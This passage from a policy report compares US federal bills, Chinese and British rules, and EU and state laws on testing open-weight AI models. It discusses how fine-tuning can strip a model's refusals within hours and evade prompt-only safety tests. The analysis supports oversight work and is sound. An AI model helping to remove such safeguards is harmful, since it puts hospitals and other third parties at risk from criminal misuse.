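| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | The government could block dangerous models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |
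| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release |

The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bipartisan bill to replace differing state rules with national ones. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says the bill's requirements include model cards, independent audits and incident reports, scaled to the size of the developer. Representative Lori Trahan's revised version no longer overrides stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft.

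The debate over these bills has focused on the companies with the most advanced models, with little attention to open weights. The sponsors' announcement of the SAFE AI Act, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), promises emergency authority to stop dangerous models but does not mention open weights. An emergency order would have the same weakness against published weights as an EU recall.

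Approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act, suits open weights better because it comes while the developer still holds the only copy. Its value would depend on what the verification organisations tested. If they tested only with prompts, a developer could get approval for a model that becomes dangerous after an hour of fine-tuning.

The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If a criminal orders a copy of a model with its safeguards removed to attack a hospital, the criminal intends the attack but the developer does not, so Congress would need to specify whose intention counts. Most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months, and several generations of open-weight models could come out in that time.

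### Banning Chinese models

Kimi K3 prompted a cruder proposal, a ban on Chinese open models in the United States. The day after the weights came out in July 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reported that the release had set off heated debate in Silicon Valley.

A ban on Chinese models could serve purposes unrelated to safeguards, such as reducing American companies' dependence on Chinese suppliers. But it is poorly suited to preventing malicious fine-tuning, because it would restrict companies while criminals ignored it, and anyone who wanted a model without refusals could remove them from an American model instead. The US and UK assessment of K3 also found it well behind the leading American models at hacking, so a model's nationality is a poor substitute for testing its capabilities.

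The best argument for a ban is that few people own a machine big enough for K3, so many would-be users would have nowhere convenient to run it if American cloud companies could not host it. But Feng reports that Alibaba's cloud unit and a computing platform using Huawei's processors had already made K3 work on Chinese hardware, so customers could look for a host abroad. A broad ban might also keep American researchers from learning how dangerous K3 is with its safeguards removed, unless it exempted them.

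### China and the United Kingdom

China's binding rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They do not require a separate test when a model's weights are published. Under a technical document published in February 2024 to support the measures, providers are to keep a bank of at least 500 questions that a service should refuse, and to check that it refuses at least 95 per cent of those sampled. A model could easily pass this test and still lose its refusals within hours through fine-tuning.

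Anyone who fine-tunes an open model and offers it to the Chinese public becomes a service provider and is responsible for what the model produces. This rule is sensible for businesses, but it does not cover someone who privately runs a copy without safeguards or who serves users only in other countries.

China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, first published in September 2024 and revised a year later, is guidance rather than law. The revised version treats the misuse of open-source models, and the spread of their defects to models built on them, as risks to manage, but it does not require a fine-tuning test. Export rules did not stop Moonshot from offering K3's weights worldwide. DeepSeek's promise to document a safety margin before it publishes its most capable models is company policy and goes beyond what these rules require.

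The United Kingdom relies on voluntary testing by its AI Security Institute. The institute's staff have worked on some of the main studies of tampering, but it needs a developer's cooperation to retrain a model before release, as it did with Kimi K3.

British criminal law may deal with some modified copies more directly. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, would make it an offence to possess or supply an AI tool made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images. The offence would depend on the tool's purpose, so it would cover even modifications that took little computation. This works for a tool with one unlawful purpose, but a general model with its refusals removed can still write poetry and debug code, so a ban on it would be much harder to define.

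The table sets these rules beside the EU's, with SB 1047 included for comparison.

| Jurisdiction | Is testing required? | Does it extend to altered weights? | Who answers for a modified copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, AI Act | Yes, for systemic-risk models | The provider must assess the risk; whether it must fine-tune the model is disputed | The modifier above a third of the original computation; below that, often nobody |
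| California, SB 1047 (vetoed) | Would have been, above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Yes, though the bill prescribed no particular test | The modifier from 3 × 10^25 operations if the cost exceeded $10 million; below that, apparently the original developer |
| California, SB 53 | Large developers must publish a framework for assessing risk and follow it | Not expressly | No specific rule |
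| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as in California | Not expressly | No specific rule, and the original developer may blame others |
| US, federal | No statute in force; three bills would require evaluations | Little discussed so far | No specific rule |
| China | Yes, for many public services | No express requirement | Whoever offers the service to the public in China |
| United Kingdom | No, testing is voluntary | Only if the developer agrees, or once the weights are public | No general rule, though criminal law may apply |
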